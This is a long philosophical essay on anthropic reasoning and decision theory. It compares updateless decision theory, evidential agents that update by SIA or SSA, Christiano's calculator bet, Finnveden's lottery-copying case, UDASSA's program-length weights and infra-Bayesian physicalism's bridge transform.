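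The remaining problems arise mainly when updateless agents deal with others. Such agents may race to commit first, and Dai saw no clear way to stop this by making them updateless about mathematical facts as well as observations. He also listed the population in which causal agents do better, and the general complaint that game theory is more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones. He knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems. He recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems together, including Newcomb's problem and anthropic reasoning, the problem that first led him to work on UDT.

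The question about preferences is pressing because many people have no settled view on whether to add up their copies' gains or average them. Someone who wakes in the experiment and wonders how the coin landed seems to be wondering about the coin rather than her own preferences. She could try to infer her preferences from which bets seem sensible to her, but her judgment of the bets may depend on how likely she thinks tails is.

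One argument that there must be something to believe appeals to frequencies. A person who goes through many copying experiments will remember a given result occurring in some proportion of them, and it seems reasonable to ask in advance what that proportion will be. A defender of UDT can answer that an outsider could list every copy and the proportion it will remember, and that there is nothing more to predict.

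The remembered proportion is also not always a good guide to betting. Suppose that in each round a machine makes two copies of a man, and all three guess whether they are the original. Those who guess correctly get a cake, and then only the original survives to the next round. After a hundred rounds, the survivor will remember having been the original every time. But if everyone guesses "copy", they get two cakes per round between them, instead of the one they would get if everyone guessed "original". Anyone who rejects the survivor's record because the copies were destroyed, and says that all three should count, has already made a decision about whom to count.

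The freedom to choose preferences also weakens UDT's case for paying in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose you assign the same value to everything that could happen if the coin landed heads, because you don't live in that world. You can then follow UDT and still refuse to pay. Defenders reply that preferences are part of the problem's description and that a decision theory shouldn't determine them. This is fair, but it means that under UDT only people who value money in worlds they know to be unreal have to pay.

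However, preferences of this kind do not always reproduce the effects of updating. When the agent's choice determines whether it will exist, it has to assign a definite value to the worlds in which it doesn't exist, and updating does not determine what that value should be.

### A prior that learning cannot correct

Dai's urn shows that an updateless agent can respond to evidence. But the agent cannot use later observations to revise the prior it used to choose its responses, so if the prior is bad, the responses may be bad too.

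A variant of the mugging by Demski and colleagues shows when an updateless agent uses evidence. The stakes are now $10 and $100, and Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, you watch some trial tosses. Suppose first that Omega predicts what you would do after the trials you actually saw. The best policy is then to pay only if, after those trials, you think the probability that Omega will ask for money is below 10/11. If you saw ten trials and all landed on the side that makes Omega ask, your estimate would be 11/12, so you would refuse.

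Suppose instead that Omega's payment depends on how likely you are to pay across all the trials you might have seen. The average coin is fair, so the best policy is to pay no matter what the trials show. An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence only when Omega's prediction depends on it.

This works well if the agent is right about what Omega does. But suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% probability to a world with a predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would hand over $100 even after seeing proof that no such predictor exists. In the remaining 99% there is no predictor, the agent sees the proof, and a stranger asks for $100. Under the prior, the policy of handing it over has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1, so the agent hands it over. This is the counterfactual mugging with different odds if the 1% was a careful estimate. But if it was a careless guess,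 the agent still has to act on it, because no later experience can lower the predictor's weight in its choice of policy.

Two agents with different priors can also get stuck in a conflict. Each may have chosen a policy of never giving way because its prior implied that the other would probably yield. When they meet and learn that they were wrong, neither policy allows backing down.

Yudkowsky denies that an updateless agent has any reason to avoid information. For such an agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Updateless agents therefore don't have to stay ignorant, but the prior still determines what the past self would have wanted.

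In the discussion under Dai's list, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that a prior must be subjective, since no prior is best for every universe. Ordinary Bayesians also start with a subjective prior, but as long as it doesn't exclude the truth, accumulating evidence will usually make it matter less, whereas an updateless agent has no such assurance.

Demski and colleagues hope to find priors under which an agent acts as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They propose the condition that what the agent does after one observation should have almost no effect on how well it fares after other observations, or on how likely each observation is. They don't yet know how to meet this condition for an agent with limited computing power, whose earliest beliefs about mathematics can be almost arbitrary.

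### A plan that nobody made

Beauty makes a plan on Sunday, and on Monday she can see herself as carrying it out. Nesov's agent never made a plan, and the people in the incubator did not exist before the coin landed. They may well ask why they should follow a plan they would have made in circumstances that never arose.

Armstrong's principle of outside details is meant to cover this, but the story of the extra drug supports it only in part. A Beauty who has forgotten Sunday still lived through it, and her preferences come from the woman who planned then. Someone could agree that forgotten memories are irrelevant and still deny that an imaginary planner has any authority over her. A defender can answer that the planner has no authority and is only a device for working out which policy best serves the agent's existing preferences. This answer is more convincing for an agent devoted to a cause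 than for a person in the incubator, who may not care what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

In a comment under his original post, Dai considered the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had time to write down the best output for every input, then returns the output listed for the input it has received. Such an agent pays Omega, because its creator would have expected to gain by building it to pay. Dai was unsure how this rule relates to UDT. The rule does identify whose interests the plan serves, which may be part of UDT's appeal to people who think about designing agents. Humans have no such creator, at least on a secular view, and even an agent that has one could ask why its creator's old expectations should outweigh what it knows now.

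Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. In one of his cases the agent can see what is in a box. Seeing it makes no difference under functional decision theory, because the agent must still consider what the box would contain on different assumptions about what the theory recommends. That is a strange thing to consider while looking into the box. Schwarz adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. Dai's "mathematical intuition" leaves this unexplained too.

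A defender of UDT can point out that anyone reading about the mugging is still in the planner's position. The reader hasn't met Omega, can see that paying is the better policy on average, and can adopt it today. But this argument gives someone who first considers the problem after the coin has landed tails no reason to pay. She can agree that it would have been wise to commit to paying before the toss, and reply that she made no such commitment.

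## Keeping the update and accepting that plan and choice differ

Someone who refuses to pay Omega because she never made the plan can give the same reason whenever a later choice differs from a plan. On this view, an agent should fit her beliefs to her evidence and choose what is best by her present beliefs. A conflict with an earlier plan does not show that she is irrational. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) applies this view to an evidential agent who updates on her situation, either by SIA or by SSA with a broad reference class. With SIA, this agent pays up to 80 cents for Beauty's coupon, although the best plan is to pay at most 67 cents.

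### The calculator bet

The researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument against such an agent that involves no sleepers or varying populations. Someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement that you think has a 50% chance of being true. You check the statement with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it shows that the statement is true. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet as if the probability were 99%.

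Now suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you are checking the same statement, each on its own calculator, and that you care about the total money they make. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true", compared with 0.01N if it is false. The bet wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

An evidential agent who sees "true" updates to 99%. She also expects every copy who sees "true" to choose as she does, so she values accepting at

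0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N.

Before checking, she would have valued a policy of accepting on "true" at 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000, a loss of about $4.50 per copy. After checking, she will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, because her odds are 0.99² to 0.01², or a probability of about 99.99%. Under the best plan, she would never risk more than $99 to win $1.

There are N copies whether or not the statement is true, so ordinary conditioning, SIA, and SSA with all the copies in the reference class all give 99%. The agent then counts the calculator's report twice, once in her credence and again in the number of copies who win or lose with her. Christiano thinks an evidential agent who cares about her copies can't avoid the second count, so he gives up the first. In his view, the arguments for updating are really about decisions. They either count the observers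 who would see a given thing or use Dutch books to show how one should bet. He concludes that an evidential agent should calculate with her prior and regard "updating" as a description of what the calculation does. With a credence of 50%, the agent stops at odds of 99 to 1, as planned.

The size of the error depends on which copies she thinks will choose as she does. Suppose she expects even the copies who see "false" to follow her, each betting on what her own calculator shows. If she accepts, 99% of the copies win and 1% lose, whether or not the statement is true. Her credence makes no difference, so she accepts odds only up to 99 to 1 even though she has updated. But if only the copies who see "true" get an offer, she goes back to betting as if the probability were 99.99%.

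Experience might not teach her to stop. One commenter on Christiano's case imagined identical reinforcement-learning programs playing the game many times. Such programs learn to repeat whatever has earned them reward. In each round, only those with one of the two readings get an offer, and each player's reward is proportional to the copies' total winnings. When the bet wins, 99% of the programs learn from it, but when it loses, only 1% do, so they learn to accept bets that lose money on average.

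Another commenter extended the problem to proofs. In this version, two independent statements each have a 50% chance of being true, and the copies can bet that both are. Half of the copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other, and an attempt succeeds whenever the statement is true. An agent who has proved her statement should be 50% confident that both are true. But all the copies have a proof if both statements are true, and only half do if just one is. If she expects everyone with a proof to bet as she does, she will risk up to $2 to win $1, whereas the best plan risks at most $1. Christiano's remedy would then seem to stop her from updating on a proof as well as on a calculator's report. She avoids the extra risk if she expects only the copies who proved the same statement to bet as she does.

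### Copying the winner of a lottery

Lukas Finnveden devised a stranger case. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also easily create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. Buying the ticket gives the charity $1 on average, so she should donate the $10.

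Suppose she considers a policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies who feel exactly as she does now. Given this policy, 1,001 agents have her present evidence if the ticket wins, and one does if it loses. Under SIA, her credence in winning is 0.01 × 1,001 / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1), or 91%, so she values the policy at $91 and adopts it.

SSA gives the same result if the reference class is broad. With a million other observers in the class, the copies raise the share of observers who have her evidence from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, so her credence in winning is again 91%. Her credence stays at 1% if the class contains only her and her copies.

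*The Anthropic Trilemma* gives an earlier recipe of this kind for someone who exists as a computer program. The program buys a lottery ticket and suspends itself before the draw. If it wins, its computer wakes a trillion copies for ten seconds, long enough to experience winning, and then merges them back into one.

Finnveden's agent does not count any winnings twice, since the charity gets $100 only once. Her mistake, if it is one, is to choose an act because of what it would lead her to believe about the draw. Jesse Clifton therefore blames EDT itself for the scheme, rather than its combination with updating. He thinks the calculator bet is much less clearly wrong.

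A causal calculation supports his diagnosis. A causal agent who uses SIA and expects to follow the policy is also 91% confident that the ticket wins. But nearly all of that confidence comes from her credence that she is a copy, and for a copy the draw is already over. Her credence that she is the original is 1/11. If she is the original, the ticket costs the charity $10 and brings it $1 on average. Buying therefore has an expected effect of −$9 × 1/11, a loss of about 82 cents, so she refuses.

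Clifton suggests looking for a theory under which an agent still updates but considers what would happen if it chose differently, as in functional decision theory. An agent following such a theory might reject the lottery scheme, but the theory would not settle the calculator bet. If the agent starts from a credence of 99% and counts the choices of all the copies who reason alike as consequences of one choice, it also reaches 99.99%.

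DiGiovanni sets schemes like the lottery aside because he thinks they pose no new kind of problem. He compares them to XOR blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has happened or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there was no disaster, so an agent following EDT pays. DiGiovanni accepts this because anyone who gets the letter and refuses to pay will find that the disaster has happened. Someone who finds paying absurd will count the lottery as further evidence against EDT.

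### What a guaranteed loss proves

An evidential thirder loses money on Rachael Briggs's bets however the coin lands. DiGiovanni replies that this depends on whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she sees before updating that taking all the bets means a certain loss. With the ten-cent bonuses, the Sunday bet by itself is worth 15 cents on average, so she takes it and commits to refusing the rest. If she cannot commit, she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in tails and finds the new bet favourable, and refusing it would not undo the Sunday bet. DiGiovanni takes the same view of the counterfactual mugging.

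Beauty can therefore use an ex ante calculation to decide which commitment to make while she can still make one. In DiGiovanni's view, that calculation does not determine what she should do later if she has made no commitment. Critics may object that a belief has no use if Beauty commits to ignoring it. DiGiovanni replies that EDT compares only the available acts, and a commitment removes some of them. Beauty still uses her belief whenever she has a choice to make.

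A critic could instead assume, as a basic principle, that every choice should follow the policy that is best under some prior. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this, but he points out that a Dutch book then can't be an argument for the principle, because only people who already accept the principle would find it persuasive. He rejects the principle because the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

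That reason suits the counterfactual mugging better than the calculator. Omega's victim knows how the coin landed. A copy who sees "true" does not know whether the statement is true, so if she refuses the bet, she is not sacrificing anything for a world she has ruled out. She and the planner disagree about how much weight to give a possibility that is still open, so DiGiovanni has to rely on a different claim here. If the copy's evidence makes one world more likely, and that world also contains more agents whose choices match hers, he sees no principled reason to ignore either fact.

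In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni supports his view with the work of the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden argues that when we assess someone's rationality, the relation between two moments of her life is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Separate people can each act rationally and still predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them. If Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday are like two people, their joint loss to a bookmaker does not show that either has made a mistake. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden uses his account of rational choice to rebut arguments that infer irrationality from such losses.

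But Hedden recognises that his thesis conflicts with conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns something should move from her old credences to those credences conditional on what she has learned. A defender of updating who relies on Hedden therefore has to say that Beauty's evidence on Monday supports a credence of 2/3 by itself, without appealing to what she believed on Sunday. The defender also gives up the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, since it too concerns losses spread over time.

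### Fitting beliefs to a decision rule

The calculator bet causes trouble for an updating agent only if she cares about her copies and counts their choices along with her own, as EDT requires. If she followed CDT, or cared only about her own money, then with a credence of 99% she would stop at odds of 99 to 1. So if the bet shows that EDT agents should not update, someone unsure about EDT should presumably update more or less depending on how unsure she is. She should also change her credence in the statement if she becomes more selfish. DiGiovanni calls this "bizarrely ad hoc" and can think of no other subject on which beliefs about the world should depend on one's values.

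He also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee the best plan. He adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which ten people stand in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. On tails all ten people pay, so a policy of accepting is worthwhile only if C is above 9.

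Someone who finds that her jacket is red has credence 10/11 in tails if she updates and 1/2 if she uses the minimal reference class. Suppose she cares equally about everyone's money. Let q be the amount by which her accepting raises the probability that each other person in a red jacket accepts. On tails she then counts a loss of 1 + 9q dollars, so the lowest C at which she accepts has the following values.

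| q | Minimal class | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 54 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |

The minimal class matches the plan only if the others are certain to choose as she does, and updating matches it only if her choice is no evidence about theirs. DiGiovanni thinks the real case may fall between these two, because people who reason the same way consciously can still differ unconsciously. If q is 1/2, she would need a credence in tails of about 65% to follow the plan. Her belief about a coin would then depend on how similar ten people's unconscious minds are.

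His other example is Conitzer's. One coin toss decides whether to build a white room or a black one, and a second decides whether to add a room of the other colour. One Beauty can wake only in the white room and another only in the black room, and they share a bank account. The result is the same as with Titelbaum's red and blue papers. Even with the minimal class, a Beauty who wakes is 2/3 confident that both rooms exist. If she follows EDT and expects the other to buy when she does, she will pay up to 80 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if both rooms exist, although the best plan is to pay no more than 67 cents.

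These cases count against anyone who says that the right credence is the one that makes EDT bet well. They are less of a problem for someone who takes the updateless view and chooses a whole policy by the prior, since she gets both the value of 9 and the price of 67 cents without needing a credence after waking. A critic in the comments on DiGiovanni's defence compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds red after blue. Both recipes work, but nobody should combine them and add red twice. In the critic's view, SIA and EDT are two ways of allowing for Beauty's extra waking, so using both must be wrong. DiGiovanni answers that he is not trying to match the plan, and that SIA is a claim about belief while EDT is a claim about choice.

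Carlsmith, who defends SIA, makes a related reply that DiGiovanni quotes. He is surprised that writers on anthropics adjust their beliefs to produce a certain bet "instead of just, you know, betting that way". He points out that plans and later choices often conflict outside anthropics too. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, though in the desert he would have wanted to be someone who pays. Nobody thinks he can resolve the conflict by believing that he is still in the desert.

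A plan can fail even when no predictors or copies are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes John Broome's example of Abraham, who must decide whether to sacrifice Isaac. If submission to God and his son's life are too different to compare, neither option is better. Abraham could then, without any false belief, set out for the mountain and turn back halfway, having both terrified his son and disobeyed God.

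Carlsmith's own remedy is more cautious than DiGiovanni's. Someone troubled by these conflicts can choose updatelessly and keep SIA as an account of what to believe. But then it is unclear what SIA is for. Carl Shulman compared the position to being a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith replies that people with other values and other decision theories will still want to know what they can infer about the world from their situation. This seems right, but it makes the belief useful mainly to people who don't choose as he suggests.

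DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, turns the complaint about fitting beliefs to bets into a general method. He imagines a friend who decides that the winning outcomes of a complicated dice game are probable because he feels strongly that he should play. The feeling that one should choose an act is not a reason for the act, though it may help in finding one. By this standard, the sense that 99.99% must be wrong proves nothing until someone says what is wrong with it. Christiano does offer a reason, which is that updating has no purpose apart from decisions, so the method does not settle the disagreement.

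### How likely was I to exist?

If updating needs its own justification, its defenders have to supply one. DiGiovanni breaks the probability that I would observe what I do, if a given world were the actual one, into three parts: the probability that I exist in that world, the probability that I am a particular observer there if I do exist, and whether that observer sees what I see (1 if so, 0 if not).

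For the second part, DiGiovanni suggests that "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could equally have belonged to any observer. In a world of N observers, each has a probability of 1/N of being me. If n of them see what I see, the probabilities add up to n/N, which must be multiplied by the probability that I exist at all. If I was certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the result is n/N, as in SSA with a broad class. If my chance of existing was proportional to N, the N's cancel and the result is proportional to n, as in SIA. He slightly prefers the first answer.

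The derivation shows which assumption separates the two rules, but it does not establish either rule. One can also say that I was bound to be the person I am, which removes the factor of 1/N and leads to the minimal class. DiGiovanni admits some sympathy for this view. The critic with the paint objected that DiGiovanni simply assumes the alternative, and it is true that he argues only that it is plausible.

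In reply to Carlsmith, Clifton defends the minimal class. He finds it unclear what justifies treating oneself, under SIA, as drawn from all possible people with one's evidence. He thinks the straightforward Bayesian view is that one is drawn from the people in the actual world who have that evidence. He supports this with an urn example that works like Burock's two boxes, and a defender of SIA can again answer that a draw from the urn was certain to happen, while her own existence was not. Neither side has derived its answer from ordinary probability theory alone.

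### When an agent can easily change its rule

Wei Dai raised another objection in the comments on DiGiovanni's defence. An agent may foresee that her later self will act against her present wishes if it updates or has indexical values. She may not want to commit it to particular acts, because it will be able to think longer than she can now. So she should instead make it updateless and remove its indexical values. Dai expected this situation to be common, in which case most moments in agents' lives would come after such a change. He found it odd that almost nobody would then follow the correct rule.

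DiGiovanni agreed that the agent should change herself, but only as judged by the prior she has at that time, which already reflects everything she has learned. Later agents would refrain from updating because their predecessors had bound them. Nobody has bound DiGiovanni, so he sees no reason to copy them. This is a good answer to the argument from numbers. Agents would bind their successors whether or not updating was correct, so the rarity of updating is little evidence against it.

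Suppose each copy in the calculator case takes two independent readings, and the agent sees "true" both times. The odds she will accept still depend on when she became updateless.

| When she stops updating | Most she will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|
| Before either reading | 99², or $9,801 |
| Between the readings | 99³, or $970,299 |
| Never | 99⁴, or about $96 million |

The best plan made before either reading stops at $9,801. An agent who changes between the readings counts the second once but keeps counting the first twice, because it is already part of her new prior. DiGiovanni's defence therefore holds even when self-modification is easy, but only for what the agent knew when she was first able to change. That is everything a person today knows, but it may be very little for an agent that can edit its own code from the start.

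DiGiovanni's rule is also not reflectively consistent, because an agent who follows it wants her successors to follow a different rule. He can accept this inconsistency. In *Against dynamic consistency*, he presents time-slice rationality as a standard of what it means to do well, and notes that an agent may do well by that standard without believing in it. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, he adds that it can be good from his present perspective for his later self to believe that updatelessness is rational, even if it isn't rational from his later self's perspective. A commenter objected that an agent may not want her later self to be confused, even if the confusion would serve her present aims.

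In the same notes from 2026, DiGiovanni uses binding commitments to answer an argument by Elga against imprecise credences, which are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Elga argues that they can lead someone to reject two bets that would together have made a certain profit. DiGiovanni replies that this shows only that the person should commit to avoiding such losses, not that her credences should be precise. He defends anthropic updating in the same way, so anyone who thinks a belief is defective if its holder must commit in advance not to act on it will reject both arguments.

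Dai also questioned why the prior at the time of the change should have any authority. Suppose you resolve today that, if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will adopt it relative to today's prior. Once convinced, you might think that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the subject. It was an accident that you didn't, and you could now act as if you had. DiGiovanni replied that only a hypothetical earlier self would see this as a mistake, and that he does not share that self's perspective. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to fix their views permanently. Dai answered that people do not follow a decision theory with a definite algorithm, so they have no existing theory to tell them which prior to keep.

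The lottery scheme is harder for DiGiovanni to answer because the power to commit does not help there. Beauty can protect herself against Briggs's bets by committing on Sunday, when she is not yet in the situation on which she will update. The lottery buyer already has the state of mind that her copies will share, so she now values a commitment to buy and copy at $91. A planner with different evidence, whose state of mind the copies would not share, would value the scheme at $1 and forbid it. But that planner would be just as attracted to a version that copied her own state of mind. DiGiovanni can accept the scheme along with EDT's other strange recommendations, or he can give up EDT, as Clifton suggests, and keep the update.

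## Weighting observers by a universal prior or by the computations that run

SSA and SIA each need an assumption that ordinary probability theory does not supply. An alternative is to start from a general method for assigning prior probabilities to hypotheses and accept whatever it implies about copies. One such view, UDASSA, treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives an observer more weight if a short program can pick her out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is about which programs the physical universe runs, and it treats the agent as one of those programs.

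### Random programs

The universal distribution gives each possible output the probability that a computer able to run any program will print it when fed bits from the tosses of a fair coin. If every program has a built-in end, so that no program is the beginning of another, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. A million zeros get a far higher probability than a million bits without a pattern, because a short program can print the zeros. The distribution is a precise version of Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction uses it as a prior over everything an agent might observe, and conditions on what the agent has observed so far.

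UDASSA is short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later rejected it, and Christiano and the computer scientist Hal Finney wrote about it afterwards. UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain noticeable change. The shortest program that prints your present experience presumably has two parts. The first computes a world from its laws and starting conditions, and the second, called the pointer, specifies whose experience to print. If the world takes k bits and the pointer takes p, your weight is 2^−(k + p).

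Nobody has shown that the shortest programs divide this way. A program might be shorter if it uses the same bits for both jobs. Christiano also prefers to assign probabilities directly to experiences, without first assuming a world that contains them. But assuming the division makes it possible to calculate what the view implies in simple cases.

### What the pointer chooses from

Suppose a world that takes k bits to describe contains n copies, all equally easy to locate. Choosing one of them takes log₂ n more bits, so each copy has a weight of 2^−(k + log₂ n), which is 2^−k divided by n. With eight copies, choosing one takes three bits, and each copy gets an eighth of the total. The copies' weights add up to 2^−k, the same as the weight of a single observer in an equally complex world. Adding copies therefore does not make the world more probable, so someone in the incubator should have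 a credence of 1/2 in heads.

That answer assumes the pointer specifies one of the people who exist, but it might specify a place instead. One bit distinguishes room 1 from room 2, and specifying room 1 takes that bit even if room 2 is empty. The table gives the weights for the incubator as multiples of 2^−k, assuming heads and tails are equally easy to describe. In the last row, a pointer to room 1 takes one bit and a pointer to room 2 takes four.

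| What the pointer describes | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the people who exist | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One of two equally simple rooms | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A room, with room 2 harder to describe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 8/17 |

We therefore can't tell whether the universal distribution favours SSA or SIA without working out what the shortest pointers are. Supporters of UDASSA have often expected it to agree roughly with SIA, as in the second row, but they need to argue for this.

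However, the universal prior limits how much extra observers can count. Each pointer, like each program, encodes where it ends, so the weights of all the observers in a world can add up to no more than 2^−k. If the person in room 1 has half of this, adding a trillion other rooms can at most double the world's weight. The weights also remain well defined if there are infinitely many copies. For example, if it takes m bits to point to room m, the rooms get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the total, and the first ten have 99.9% of it. SIA, by contrast, cannot spread credence evenly over infinitely many people.

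### Copies that are easy to find

The weights of infinitely many copies can have a finite sum only if some copies weigh more than others. UDASSA usually gives copies unequal weights even when there are only a few, which is harder to accept.

Suppose 1,024 copies wake in identical rooms, one of which has a large sign on its roof that nobody inside can see. Pointing to the room with the sign takes one bit. Pointing to any other room takes eleven, one to indicate that it isn't the room with the sign and ten to give its number. The copy under the sign then has a weight of 1/2 × 2^−k, and each of the others has 1/2,048 × 2^−k. A copy who follows UDASSA should therefore be about 50% confident that the sign is above her. Under SSA or SIA, she would give this a probability of 1 in 1,024.

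Every copy is then offered a bet that pays her $1 if she is under the sign and costs her 50 cents if she isn't. Each expects to gain about 25 cents, so she accepts. One copy wins $1, and the other 1,023 lose a total of $511.50. A planner who cared equally about all the copies would have forbidden the bet.

The conflict disappears if the planner cares about each copy in proportion to her weight. Some people who favor the universal distribution interpret the weights this way, as amounts of concern instead of probabilities. Such preferences are consistent but hard to defend. An injury to someone in an unmarked room would count about a thousandth as much as the same injury to the person under the sign, although the two people are alike in every way that seems relevant.

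UDASSA provides only a prior, and an agent who updates it in the ordinary way can still depart from her plans. In the green-room case with an ordinary coin and twenty equally simple pointers, waking in a green room again raises her credence in heads to 90%, so the paperclip bet she had planned to refuse looks favourable. An updateless agent could use the universal distribution as her prior over worlds and refuse the bet, but the refusal would come from how she chooses. She would need the pointers only if she cared more about copies who are easy to find.

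### Languages, thick computers and a prior nobody can compute

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that a translator lets a computer run programs written in any other language. If the translator is c bits long, changing the language changes a weight by a factor of at most 2^c, and a long enough series of observations will outweigh any fixed factor.

This is a good reply for predicting observations. It helps less with copies, because when two copies have exactly the same experience, no observation could correct the language's bias toward one of them. In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy compares choosing a prior to choosing a universal computer, and expects at most to identify a family of priors that differ by constant factors. Dai had already told her that he would find a subjective or arbitrary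 choice of prior unsatisfying.

Christiano used a case about thick computers to argue for UDASSA. In this case, a mind runs on a computer two atoms thick, which is then split into two layers that each go on running the same program. If we count minds, one mind must become two at some point, but nothing in the gradual separation marks that point. Under UDASSA, two equally long pointers lead to the mind before the split, one for each layer. After the split, each pointer leads to a separate computer, so the total weight stays the same.

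But the argument also implies that a simulated person should pay to be moved to a thicker computer, even though she would not notice any difference. It assumes, too, that the shortest pointers pick out layers of atoms. If they pick out computers instead, there is one computer before the split and two after it. Someone who counts minds can also reply that many important distinctions have vague boundaries.

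Finally, no program can compute the universal distribution exactly, since no general method can tell whether a program will eventually print something or run forever. Defenders can say that it is an ideal to approximate, like perfect Bayesian reasoning, but a quick estimate from a medical test does approximate the Bayesian calculation, whereas nobody knows how to begin a rough search for the shortest pointer to herself. The shortest description of a row of ten rooms may start from the left, the right or some landmark, and each choice makes a different person the most probable. If she has no idea which is right, she can spread her credence evenly over the ten, but that doesn't tell her how to compare a world of ten people with one of ninety, which is the question on which SSA and SIA disagree.

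### Beliefs about physics and about mathematics

An agent that used the exact universal distribution would have no uncertainty about Yudkowsky's logical coin. Any program that calculates the 256th binary digit of pi gets it right, so a world built on the wrong digit would need a special, longer program. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a theory in which the agent is uncertain about the results of computations as well as physics.

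The theory also doesn't use pointers. Kosoy and Appel discuss "bridge rules", which translate the state of the universe into an agent's observations. They argue that an agent that relies on these rules gives its own observations too special a status. For example, every pixel of its camera going black is a simple event in terms of its observations, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens needs only a few extra bits. But covering the camera with a towel should not make the agent unsure about physics. The event is complicated to describe in physical terms, so an agent that describes the world physically will give the hypothesis very little weight.

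An agent that is part of the universe is too small to contain a complete description of it, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses it considers. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for analysing learning agents in this position. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges each option by the worst expected result in the set. If it believes only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, it uses 60% to judge a picnic and 20% to judge a bet that pays if it rains.

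### The bridge transform

A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on some list. Only one such assignment is mathematically correct, and the agent doesn't know which. Let Γ be the set of computational universes and Φ the set of possible physical histories. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over Γ × Φ. It can, for example, require that a screen show whatever a certain program prints, without fixing what the program prints.

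The theory describes which programs run using α, the subset of Γ that contains every computational universe the physical facts don't rule out. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody has worked out the product or arranged objects in seven rows of nine, and nothing else physical depends on it, α includes some universes in which the answer is 63 and others in which it is 42. Once someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, only the universes with 63 remain in α.

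The bridge transform turns a hypothesis about pairs (γ, φ) into beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ). It includes every distribution over triples that meets two conditions:

- γ is always a member of α, so the true outputs never conflict with the physical facts.
- Take any function that replaces each computational universe with another. Apply it to γ, discard the cases in which the new γ falls outside α, and then leave α out. The remaining distribution over pairs must already belong to the original hypothesis.

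(The theory allows distributions that add up to less than 1, which leaves room for the discarded cases.) The second condition means that if the agent starts with a possibility it accepts and changes any mathematical result on which nothing physical depends, it gets a possibility that it had already accepted.

Kosoy and Appel work out the case of a single program that prints 0 or 1. The agent has no idea which, but believes that a lamp will light with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and 0.3 if it prints 0. The transform then implies that the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. The universe certainly runs the program if the lamp always lights on 1 and never on 0, but may not be running it if the output makes no difference to the lamp.

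This would not work with ordinary probabilities, because an agent with a single probability distribution would find that the universe runs more or less every program. To ask whether the universe is running a particular program, an agent must have uncertainty about that program's output that it does not express as a probability.

### An agent without a word for "me"

The list of programs includes the agent's own source code, which takes the agent's memories and observations as input. The bridge transform can therefore show on which inputs the universe runs the agent, and this information replaces the pointer. However many copies wake in green rooms, the only fact about which computations run is that the universe runs the code on the input "green". The copies' locations and the thickness of their computers make no difference.

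A loss function measures how bad each outcome is. Here it depends only on γ and α, not on which copy is judging, so all the copies judge an outcome by the same function. Even an agent that cares only about its own experiences cares about whatever its code experiences, including the experiences of all its copies. In reply to Dai's worry about indexical values, Kosoy said that her agents can be selfish in this limited sense, in which copies value each other symmetrically, and that rational agents ought to agree to value each other this way anyway.

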